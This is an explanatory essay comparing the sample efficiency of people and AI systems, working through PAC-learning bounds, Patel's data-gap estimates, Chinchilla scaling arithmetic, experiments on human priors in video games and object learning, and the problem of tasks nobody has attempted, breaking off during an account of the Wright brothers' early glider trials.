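# Sample efficiency in people and AI, and the problem of tasks no one has attempted

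## What sample efficiency measures and how the question arose

Sample efficiency describes how few samples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill at a task. A sample is one unit of experience, such as a labelled photograph, a word of text, a move in a game or a finished case at work. The measure comes from machine learning, where data are often expensive, and is now also used to compare AI systems with people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) offers it as one definition of intelligence: how much data one has to see in a domain before one can work in it "fluently and competently".

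People usually do far better in such comparisons, by a margin that depends on what one counts. But people also do things that nobody has done before, and counting seems not to work for these because there are no examples to count.

### The objection and the reply

That difficulty came up in mid-2025, in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI. Byrnes (2025) argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI). He argued that AGI will eventually come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's and far cheaper to train.

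Part of Byrnes's case concerns how an AI learns a job that is new to it, such as some industrial design workflow. He says economists expect people to do the research and development that fits the AI to the job, while those who expect LLMs to reach AGI think other AIs will do it. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it, because a sufficiently general learner can "just figure it out", as people do. *Foom & Doom 1* gives the example of a new type of remotely operated robot, which an ordinary person gets rapidly better at handling within a few hours, without any research project.

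Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that he saw no important distinction between an AI picking up the skill directly and first building itself a training course. Either way the result is an AI that can do the job, he argued, and what matters is whether the process is quick and cheap. He suggested that any disagreement might be over how sample-efficient people expect AIs to become. Byrnes held that the distinction was real, since gathering training data can be slow, expensive or impossible. He added in a parenthesis that talk of sample efficiency is often misleading: "Humans often do things that have never been done before ..." He asked what the measure could even mean in that case.

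Greenblatt answered that one can still "loosely evaluate" an AI's sample efficiency against a person's wherever some learning takes place, including on the job, by comparing how well each learns from some body of data. He agreed that the comparison has no meaning for tasks in which people use no learning, and he granted that the line between learning and other cognitive abilities is fuzzy.

People succeed at tasks for which no samples exist. We can still compare learners where some learning occurs, but nobody can say exactly where learning stops and other abilities begin.

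A year later, Byrnes commented on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay which argues that most of the apparent human advantage comes from unfair comparisons. He wrote that he does believe the brain is much more sample-efficient than existing neural networks, in the sense that matters for guessing how much computing power future AI will need, but that pinning the comparison down is "a bit subtle". His complaint is therefore only about what a count of samples can show about tasks that have no samples.

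### How AI systems learn

An LLM is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set most of them during pretraining. The network receives text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Frontier models train on tens of trillions of tokens, far more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime. This gives them broad knowledge and skills before anyone gives them a specific task.

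Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them (for code, the checker may be a program that runs it), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. Patel describes this as a way of manufacturing data, in which developers use computing power to find good attempts and the model then learns to predict them much as it learned to predict text. But if the model has no chance of finding a correct solution, there is nothing to reinforce. For that reason, he argues, developers also need huge numbers of demonstrations by human experts. Training a model to imitate demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning.

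All of these procedures change the weights. In-context learning adapts the model to its current input without changing them. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a frontier model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, and it can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. This adaptation exists only in the network's activity while it processes that input, so it disappears with the input unless something else preserves it. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that preserve it in memory stores, which keep past experience and return it to the model later without retraining.

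A learning curve plots performance against the number of samples seen. To get a sample-efficiency figure from it, one picks the level of performance that counts as success, called the criterion, and reads off how many samples the learner needed to reach it. Because two learners' curves can cross, the choice of criterion can change which learner is more efficient. Suppose learner A gets 80% of test cases right after 50 samples and never improves, while learner B needs 200 samples to reach 80% and climbs to 95% by 1,000 samples. A is four times as efficient if the criterion is 80%, but only B reaches a criterion of 90%.

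Curves also differ between kinds of learner. *Foom & Doom 1* cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws in which LSTMs (an older network design) and transformers (the design of today's LLMs) follow separate curves. Byrnes, whose argument is more about computing power than data, concludes that the curves of current systems are irrelevant to a new type of learning algorithm. The separate curves at least show that a figure for one kind of learner may not hold for another.

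### Counting the examples a learner needs

Learning theory has an exact version of sample efficiency, called sample complexity. Mohri's *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets* describes it as the amount of training data needed for successful learning. The standard framework, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. It defines both "probably" and "approximately correct" precisely.

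Take a spam filter, an example Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, also uses. The learner receives emails with correct labels, spam or not spam, which come at random and independently from the same stream of mail on which it will later have to perform. It starts with a finite set H of candidate rules, or hypotheses, and one of them is correct. Its method could hardly be simpler: return any rule that agrees with every example so far. Let ε be the error rate one is willing to accept on new mail ("approximately"), and δ the acceptable probability that an unlucky draw of examples leads to a worse rule than that ("probably"). Writing |H| for the number of rules in H and ln for the natural logarithm, the following number of examples is enough, in the form that Zhang (2021), in *PAC learning*, gives:

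n = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

To prove the formula, we call a rule bad if it mislabels at least a fraction ε of all mail. A bad rule labels one random email correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, so it agrees with all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all n examples is at most |H|e^(−εn). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for n gives the formula.

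For example, a learner might see which of 20 suspicious words each email contains and have to work out which of them are trigger words, where an email is spam if it contains at least one trigger word. Each word either is a trigger or isn't, so there are 2^20 possible rules, a little over a million. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives 20 × (13.86 + 3.00), or about 338 examples. If the learner already knows that 15 of the words are harmless, only 2^5 = 32 rules remain, and about 130 examples suffice.

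Both learners use the same method and differ only in what they knew before the first email arrived. That knowledge saved 208 examples. Each halving of the candidate set saves about 14 examples (ln 2 divided by ε), whether the halving comes from evolution, schooling or a designer's choice. Because the number of examples depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, knowledge has to rule out a great many candidates before the count falls much. With 32 rules instead of a million, a learner still needs more than a third as many examples.

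If the narrowing continues until only one rule remains, the learner needs no examples, since the only rule it has is the correct one. The formula still gives 60, because it states how many examples are sufficient, which may be more than are necessary. A learner's prior is whatever it brings to the task before its first sample. Someone who sees only a very low count, even zero, therefore can't tell whether it reflects the learner's prior or how well it learns.

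If the learner instead starts with no restrictions, any way of sorting emails into spam and not spam is a candidate. With 20 words there are 2^20 distinct emails and 2^(2^20) ways to label them, and the formula requires about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of distinct emails. Mohri notes that a class containing every possible labeling is not PAC-learnable, because the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of features. Without some prior, a learner has no basis for guessing whether an email it has not seen is spam.

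These figures also assume that one of the candidate rules is exactly right, which is often false in practice. In Karlin's example, medical indicators such as blood pressure may not determine whether a patient has a disease. For such cases Karlin gives the bound n = (1/2ε²) ln(2|H|/δ), which ensures that every rule's error on the examples is within ε of its error on new cases. For the million spam rules, this bound requires 3,511 examples, compared with 338 under the earlier formula. Both formulas also assume that a stream of examples is available, which is not true in Byrnes's case.

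### Five parts of every figure

A theorem of this kind specifies everything its number depends on, but people usually leave some of this out when they cite figures in ordinary discussion. A sample-efficiency figure is meaningful only for a specified learner, task, unit of sample, criterion and starting state, because changing any of these can change the figure.

Suppose that Maria, who is learning to drive, first parallel parks neatly between two cars on her fifteenth attempt. The number of attempts she needed seems to be a fact about her.

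Part of it is. Her brother, who has had the same lessons, might need twenty-five attempts. But if an instructor sits beside her and tells her when to turn the wheel, the learner is in effect Maria and the instructor together, and they may need only six. AI systems raise the same question about where the learner ends. Jiang and colleagues distinguish adapting the model itself from adapting the tools around it, and they mostly class external memory as a tool. A model whose weights never change can improve from one week to the next because its file of notes grows. Whether the model has learned anything depends on whether the file counts as part of it.

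How much practice Maria needs depends on how hard the task is and on the range of situations in which she must succeed. A van on a steep street would take her longer. Fifteen attempts may be enough for the quiet street where she practises but far too few for any street in town. The PAC framework deals with this by assuming that practice and test come from the same source, which may not hold outside a laboratory.

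The same practice can be measured in different units. Fifteen attempts might also be an hour and a half of practice or two hundred turns of the wheel. These conversions do no harm as long as everyone states them. The Atari 100k benchmark, which tests how quickly a program learns old video games, allows 100,000 steps of play, equal to 400,000 frames or about two hours. It is harder to choose between units that do not convert at a fixed rate. Patel observes that a student may practise a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common form of reinforcement learning has the model produce hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. If the student and the model work through the same book, they have had the same amount of experience measured in problems, but the model has had hundreds of times as much measured in attempts.

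The number of examples needed also depends on the criterion for success. Parking neatly once, on the fifteenth try, is a lenient standard; if Maria has to succeed nine times out of ten, she may need sixty attempts. In the spam example, lowering the acceptable error rate from 5% to 1% raises the number of examples from 338 to 1,686, even with the same million candidate rules. People and AI systems often face different standards, since a person may count as competent after a few good performances, while the developers of a product have to worry about its rare failures.

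The starting state is the main source of misleading comparisons between people and machines. If Maria had spent her summers reversing trailers on a farm, she might have parked properly on the third attempt, and an observer who didn't know about the farm would have called her a remarkably fast learner. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the sample efficiency of neural networks is likewise "poorly defined without a specification of priors", because the same network design can look hopeless when it learns from scratch and very quick when it builds on earlier training. The essay also argues that most comparisons with startling ratios are between a person, who has the benefit of evolution and years of life, and a network that starts with random weights.

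## How earlier data and prior knowledge change the comparison

Maria's summers on the farm would save her about a dozen attempts at parking. When we compare a person with a language model, both have far more earlier experience than experience with the task, and their earlier experience is so different that people disagree about how to count it.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the writer and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are far more sample-efficient than AI. He also answered three objections: that evolution has already trained the brain, that his count of the data people learn from leaves out what they see and feel, and that brains are bigger than current models.

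### Words heard and hours driven

Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. (Eighteen years of 16-hour days give 210 million.) He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times a person's 200 million words, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which would require a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. Large open models whose training data is public used about 15 to 40 trillion, or 75,000 to 200,000 times a person's words. Tokens are a little shorter than words on average, but that matters little at this scale.

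The estimate of how many words a person encounters is fairly solid. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank made his own estimate of about 30 million words by age 20 for someone who grows up with little language around them, and 400 million for someone who reads two or three books a week. The amount of data used to train models keeps growing. GPT-3, from 2020, trained on 500 billion tokens, which is 2,500 times a human total of 200 million words. Chinchilla, from 2022, trained on about a trillion, or 5,000 times that total. The ratio has since grown at least tenfold, while the models have become far more capable.

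The ratio measures how much data developers chose to use, and they kept adding data long after their models knew more facts than any person does. If it measured how well models learn, its growth since 2022 would mean that they have become much worse learners. The ratio isn't tied to any level of performance. To measure sample efficiency, one would have to fix a level, such as an adult's command of English, and find the smallest amount of text that brings a model to it.

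Frank offers better evidence of a gap. A child who hears a tenth as much language as other children can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. But he wrote in 2023 that language models trained on about as much text as a person encounters produced at best incoherent continuations and showed no in-context learning.

Patel's other main example is driving. A teenager learns in about 20 hours. Even if one adds some 16 years of experience with the physical world, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Mileage allows a rough check. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion with its software driving under their supervision. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 333 million for Tesla. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours.

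| Compared with | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of lessons | 330,000 times | 17 million times |
| Lessons plus 16 years awake | about 70 times | 3,600 times |

Tesla's ratio falls within Patel's range, but Waymo's does not. The choice of starting state alone changes either ratio by a factor of more than 4,000. Mileage is also only a proxy for training data, since neither company necessarily trains on every mile and both train on simulated driving as well. The teenager and the AI systems are also held to different standards, since a teenager is still a novice after 20 hours.

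### Evolution as pretraining

One argument is that evolution pretrained the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so it is unfair to compare what a person experiences in a lifetime with everything a model has ever seen. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store the result of that pretraining. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas a frontier model's weights fill terabytes.

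His figure is generous. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities and so 2 bits of information, which comes to 750 megabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strengths act roughly like a neural network's weights. Storing one bit for each synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

So people cannot have inherited a trained network from evolution, but they could have inherited a prior, and a useful prior can be very short. In the spam example, 20 bits are enough to record which of the 20 words are harmless, and that information cuts the number of examples needed by more than half. The genome has room for 6 billion bits, so we can infer almost nothing from its size about how many samples evolution saves a child.

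Patel accepts that evolution gave people something, and suggests it was good hyperparameters and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings developers fix before training, such as the size of the network, and a loss function defines the error that training tries to reduce. Frank describes two other possibilities from developmental psychology. Infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or the layout of their brains may lead them to acquire it very quickly. Any of these would let a child learn from less data, though none would appear as stored weights.

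When we ask whether people are better learners than AI systems, we can count this inheritance as part of the person. To find out whether the brain runs a better learning algorithm, though, we have to separate the algorithm from any knowledge that came with it, and the size of the genome does not help with that.

Patel's second reply is more persuasive, because it compares a person and a model that have both already learned a lot. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. AI developers, he says, hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill, even though the model has finished pretraining. The experts write example solutions, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. If pretraining merely gave the model the equivalent of evolution and childhood, one would expect it to learn later skills with little extra teaching.

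Models can learn some later skills from very little data, such as using a new notation after one example. They need much more when developers change the weights so that the model does professional work reliably. But the number of experts reflects how much data developers choose to buy, and they have reason to keep buying while more data improves the product. That amount may be well above what the model needs to reach the level of a newly trained employee. Patel cites no experiment that counts how many examples an educated adult and a pretrained model each need to learn the same skill to the same standard.

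### What the senses add

A child also sees, hears, touches and moves, and a count of words leaves this out. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated how much visual data a child receives by age four. He assumed that 2 million optic-nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in those four years. That makes about 1.15 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes per token, is 20 terabytes, so the four-year-old has received 57 times as much.

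The 2026 essay that attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons revises this estimate. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20% more information instead of doubling it. With a million fibres per eye, the total is 12 million bits a second. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds, and so has received 2.4 × 10^15 bits through the eyes.

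The essay also uses a larger, more recent training set of 40 trillion tokens. It counts 4 bits per token, assuming that a token has about four characters and that each character carries about one bit a reader could not have predicted. The text then comes to 1.6 × 10^14 bits, and the child is ahead by a factor of 15.

The same 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. The model has had 400,000 times as much data as the child if we count words, but the child has had 15 times as much as the model if we count bits. Both comparisons are valid, but the conversion between the two units is very uncertain. Patel puts all the sensory data of a childhood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, without explaining how. At 4 bits per token, the optic-nerve estimate comes to 600 trillion tokens by the age of 12, roughly a thousand times Patel's figure or more. Repetition must explain part of the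 difference, since a child who looks at the same bedroom wall for an hour learns little from most of what they see, and the optic-nerve estimate does not correct for that.

Patel's main reply is that blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same argument and estimates that more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain is visual, though he warns that the figure is from memory and that he had not checked it. People who are blind from birth get none of this visual data, yet they are as competent as sighted people except where sight itself is needed. Byrnes also points out that frontier models train on images, which a fair count would have to include.

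This is strong evidence that people's general abilities do not come from the sheer amount they see. Their other senses may still contribute. If Byrnes's estimate is right, a blind child still receives about 1% of 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or as much as 6 trillion tokens of text. The child also handles things, moves around and talks with people. Frank lists two advantages of this kind. Children can perceive the things that words refer to, and many of the words come in conversations that adults simplify for them. A parent who says "ball" while the child is holding one supplies information that a model has to learn from many sentences about balls.

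Patel goes further and claims that deaf people who sign and read take in the equivalent of far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no count to support this, and a child in a household of fluent signers may well see language all day.

### The size of the brain

Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance, so the brain's size could explain the gap in sample efficiency between people and AI. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, roughly 20 times the 5 trillion weights that Patel assumes for a frontier model.

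The "Chinchilla" paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) provides a formula for checking. It predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

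Call the second term P and the third Q. P is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and Q the extra loss due to its limited data. The computing power for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. Making N 1% larger lowers P by about α% of its value. It also means making D 1% smaller, which raises Q by about β% of its value. At the best split, called compute-optimal, the two changes cancel:

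αP = βQ, so P = (β/α)Q

Now suppose the model can grow without limit. P shrinks to zero. To keep the loss where it was, Q may rise to fill the space, from Q to Q(1 + β/α). Since Q equals B/D^β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82 raised to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. An infinitely large model would need about an eighth of the data. Patel arrives at "a factor of ~10". A model 20 times larger, which is the size of the brain if each synapse counts as one weight, would cut the data needed by a factor of 4.5. How many weights a synapse is worth is very uncertain, but by this formula no model size can cut the data by more than a factor of 8.5. Dividing the 50,000 to 500,000 from the word count by 8.5 still leaves 5,900 to 59,000.

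Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published graph and found that the formula with its printed constants did not fit them. This was partly because β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, and partly because the fitting procedure had stopped before it reached the best values. Correcting the rounding alone leaves the ceiling at 8.5, but their own fit, with α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, lowers it to 7.1. Moving each exponent up or down by one standard error keeps the ceiling between 6.4 and 8.0.

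Patel's claim that different constants would not change the nature of the result holds for these constants but not in general. If α and β were both 0.1, the same expression would give 2^10, or 1,024.

The factor also depends on the starting model. Developers often train a small model on more text than is compute-optimal for its size, because a small model is cheaper to run. For a model trained on ten times the optimal amount, both the original and the corrected constants give a ceiling of about 29. Patel's frontier model is not overtrained in this way, because the corrected formula recommends around 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens for 5 trillion weights, which is well within his range.

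A greater worry is that the calculation applies the formula far outside the range of the runs used to fit it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the formula's recommended split of a compute budget between network size and data, but a brain is very far from that split. Two hundred million words spread over 100 trillion synapses is one word for every 500,000 synapses. The formula fits badly even at much less extreme ratios. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the losses were much higher than in comparable runs, which they could not explain. These runs had the fewest tokens per weight, fewer than 0.4. Very large ordinary networks with very little data may therefore do even worse than the formula predicts.

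The formula also adds separate terms for size and data. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law in which the two interact. On one full collection of training runs, that law's error when extrapolating to larger amounts of data was 0.88, compared with 1.98 for the additive law, and it was more accurate in most of the other comparisons. The usual formula therefore implies a ceiling of 7 or 8, but a different formula could imply a different ceiling. Still, explaining a factor of 50,000 by size alone would require a law quite unlike the one that fits today's models.

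### Experiments that change what the learner knows

Researchers can more easily change how much a learner's existing knowledge helps with a task than they can vary evolution, the senses or brain size. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this with a simple platform game in which a figure has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They redrew the game so that the pictures helped less and less, but kept the layout, the reward and the shortest route to the door the same. They recruited a separate group of 120 people online for each version and told them nothing about the goal.

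| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space textured, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
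| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects masked | about 20 | about 40 |

With all the cues masked, people took about eleven times as long and moved around almost at random. Many gave up, so the researchers had to raise the payment. Many of those who finished said they had done it by memorising the game. When the researchers took away one assumption at a time, people did worst without very general ones: that things which stand out are worth visiting, and that things which look alike behave alike. Knowing what a key is for mattered less.

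Dubey and colleagues checked whether the new pictures had made the game harder for any learner by giving similar versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program with no knowledge of the world. Masking the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces did not significantly change how long the program took. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns alike.

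In the smaller game, people finished the original version in about 3,000 actions and a redrawn version in 6,500, while the program needed about 4 million for either. Removing the familiar pictures cut the human advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600. If the elevenfold slowdown in the larger game applied here too, people would need about 33,000 actions and would still be 120 times as efficient as the program. But this estimate combines results from two games, and the program could not solve the larger one.

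The elevenfold slowdown is not a clean measure of how much prior knowledge helps. Even in the hardest version, people still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the figure left and that games have goals, so some of their remaining advantage must come from that knowledge. Masked pictures can also mislead players as well as withhold help. Players did worse with misleading pictures than with plain blocks, so someone with the wrong expectations may be slower than someone with none. In another of the researchers' games, 30 people went straight to a princess and missed rewards hidden elsewhere, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

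*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program given human-like assumptions. It assumes that a game consists of kinds of objects, that objects may have goals, and that when two objects touch, one may push, destroy or pick up the other. It looks for the set of rules that best explains what it has observed. To learn more, it brings together kinds of objects that it has not yet observed touching. It then uses its current best rules to simulate possible moves and choose a plan.

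The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. They scored each learner by multiplying the share of levels it won by the number of levels it won per step of play. In the game Bait, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the typical person, which gives a score of at least 0.005. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program, took 250,000 steps to win two levels, which gives a score of 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower.

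EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times on 22. People usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, when a program like DDQN is still choosing actions at random.

So gaps of a thousandfold or more can disappear without any new discovery about how brains learn. But the result doesn't show that prior knowledge alone closed them, because EMPA also explores and plans differently from DDQN. EMPA failed badly on many games when Tsividis and colleagues replaced its deliberate exploration with random exploration, and it couldn't win a single level of some games when they removed parts of its planning.

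EMPA also had help that people did not. It received a list of objects and their positions, whereas people had to make sense of a screen. It described rules in a subset of the language that the games' designers had used to write the rules, so its candidates already had the right form. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible sets of rules, but about 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to single one out if each answer halves the number of candidates. Byrnes objected that EMPA is not a deep learning system and so provides no evidence about the deep learning gap. EMPA does at least show that a very large ratio on a game is weak evidence for an unknown learning algorithm.

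In both of these studies, the deep learning programs had no prior training. In *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared people with networks that had already been trained on images. They designed 128 unfamiliar 3D objects on a computer and arranged them in 64 pairs. On each trial, a person saw one object from a pair for a fifth of a second, at a random size, angle and position against a random background, then pressed one of two keys to identify it and found out whether the answer was right. Each session had 100 trials. Seventy people took part, with about 50 working on each pair.

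People could only guess on the first trial, but they were right 65% of the time on the second. They reached 75% after about four images and came close to their final level of 87% after about six.

The 1,932 models did the same task with the same feedback. Each used one layer of a network that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. That layer stayed fixed during the task, and the model learned only a simple rule for turning its output into a choice of key. All the models did worse than people over the first five trials, though the best were only slightly behind. By the last few trials, many matched or outperformed people. Over the whole session, the best model averaged 88%, compared with 82% for people, although five individuals did better than the model.

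When people and AI both start with working vision, people have an advantage only early in a 100-image session. The learning curves cross, so which learner is more efficient depends on the criterion. The gap is also of a different order from those in the video games.

Lee and DiCarlo also examined why some models learned more like people than others. The choice of pretrained layer accounted for 99.4% of the variation in how closely the models' learning curves matched the human ones, and the choice of learning rule for 0.1%. This fits the view that what looks like fast learning is mostly the result of good preparation. However, the seven learning rules were simple and closely related, so the experiment did not test what a very different rule might do. It also matched the starting states only loosely, since pretraining on labelled photographs is not equivalent to the experience people gain in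 childhood. Because the images disappeared before anyone could move their eyes, the study may also underestimate how quickly people learn new objects in ordinary life.

### Holding the data fixed

Byrnes thinks the driving example still holds after most of these corrections. He agrees that comparing a teenager's lessons with the driving of a company's whole fleet is unfair. But he argues that no existing learning algorithm could learn to drive like a person from the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

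The essay's author replied that the computer in the car is part of the problem. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each, which is several thousand times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger model of an existing type could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but accepted that some ideas about how to learn from earlier experience are still missing. Even if that forecast came true, people could still disagree about which learner had been more efficient, because two years is hundreds of times as long as 30 hours of lessons but much shorter than the person's life before the lessons.

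Byrnes's thought experiment avoids this difficulty by giving both learners the same data and comparing how much skill each acquires, rather than how much data each needs to reach the same skill. No one then has to convert words into bits or hours into miles. Frank recommends this approach for language and points to the BabyLM challenge, in which entrants train models on 10 million or 100 million words, about as much as a child hears.

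His observation about models trained on so little text comes close to such a test, and the models do much worse than children. So a gap remains in learning language from scratch with a human-sized amount of text. The data still differ somewhat, because a child's words come with sights, actions and replies. Frank notes that there are too few recordings of children's conversations to train a large language model. Until there are enough, we won't know how well a model would learn from a child's whole experience.

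The evidence is more mixed for learners that have already been educated. With new objects, people do better than programs only over the first few images. Patel may be right that people need far fewer examples to learn professional skills, but he infers this from what developers buy. Prinster (2019), in *On sample efficiency in artificial and biological agents*, proposed a more direct method, which gives people and programs initial training meant to even out their prior knowledge before comparing them on tasks. This training can give a program some of what people know, but it can't remove people's inborn assumptions. Those assumptions come from the same genome as people's way of learning, and every human participant brings both.

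## What it means for a task never to have been attempted

In every comparison so far, people could do the task, so researchers could at least estimate how much practice it took. Byrnes asked what sample efficiency could mean for things nobody has done before. That phrase covers several situations, and his question is much harder to answer in some than in others.

### Four kinds of novelty

Parallel parking is new to Maria at her first lesson, though millions of people can do it. A company's private procedure for settling insurance claims may be absent from an AI model's training data, even though staff follow it every day. Before December 1903, people had attempted powered flight but had not achieved it. When an engineer has just built a new type of remotely operated robot, as in Byrnes's example, nobody has yet attempted to steer it.

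| The task is | Records a learner could use | Human learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| New to this learner | Usually many | Available |
| Absent from the training data | May exist, but the model has not seen them | Available if someone watches people learn |
| Attempted but never achieved | Failures only | Stops short of success |
| Never attempted by anyone | None | None |

Byrnes's objection applies most clearly to tasks nobody has attempted, but many famous achievements involved tasks that people had attempted before. Open problems in mathematics, some of which AI systems have now solved, often have a long history of failed attempts. A failed attempt is also a sample, and it can be useful if it shows that some approach does not work.

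We can call a task zero-sample if no record of any earlier attempt exists when the learner begins. Someone may have attempted the task before, but an unrecorded attempt is no use to a later learner.

When no one has attempted a task, the learner has no data on it, and researchers have no human learning curve to compare with an AI system's. Either the data or the curve can be missing without the other. A factory may have years of sensor readings from a machine but no human curve, because nobody has ever learned to spot a coming fault in it. The insurance company could measure how quickly its trainees learn the claims procedure, which would give a human curve for a task on which an outside model has no data.

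When no one has attempted a task, the lack of data makes it harder to learn, and the lack of a human learning curve makes a learner's performance harder to judge. The first attempt starts to supply data, but one person's success helps little with judging other learners, because it gives only a single curve from someone with an unusual history. Everyone who comes later can find out how that person did it, or at least that it is possible, so they start from a different state. Nobody can now recruit engineers who have never heard of aeroplanes to repeat the first attempts at building one, whereas developers can restart an AI model from the same weights as often as they like.

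### The argument in full

Byrnes put his objection as a question. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sample efficiency relates performance at a task to the number of samples of that task.
2. A task nobody has attempted has no samples.
3. People sometimes succeed at such tasks.
4. So for these tasks the measure gives zero or an undefined ratio, and it cannot rank learners.

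People do succeed at tasks no one has attempted before, and their success is often unremarkable. Somebody has to be the first to steer each new type of robot or play each new board game. These successes have little in common with the invention of the aeroplane, so we can infer little about how hard a task is from the fact that nobody has attempted it. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### How finely to describe a task

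Every task is new if you describe it in enough detail. A spam filter has never processed this exact message, and Maria has never parked in this gap between these two cars. If only exact matches counted as samples, no task would have any, and the objection would apply to spam filters as much as to inventions. But if the task is described as broadly as "getting a machine to do what I want", most adults have had thousands of samples.

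The PAC framework avoids the problem by treating a whole stream of cases, such as one person's mail, as a single task. Nobody has collected such a stream for an unattempted task, so someone has to decide which earlier experiences count as experience of that task.

The work of Wilbur and Orville Wright shows how much depends on that decision. Strictly speaking, others had already attempted powered flight when they took it up. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the brothers recount that Hiram Maxim had given up after spending $100,000, that a machine Clément Ader built with French government money had failed, and that the glider pilots Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher had died in their experiments. But the brothers described their tests in enough detail for us to count them.

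The Wright brothers thought the main obstacle was a lack of practice. By their reckoning, Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, about ten seconds at a time. They hoped to "practice by the hour instead of by the second" by flying a glider on a rope in a steady wind. The plan failed because their 1900 glider needed a much stronger wind than they had calculated, and they went home with two minutes of practice from about a dozen free glides. The larger glider they built for 1901 produced barely a third of the lift the published figures predicted.

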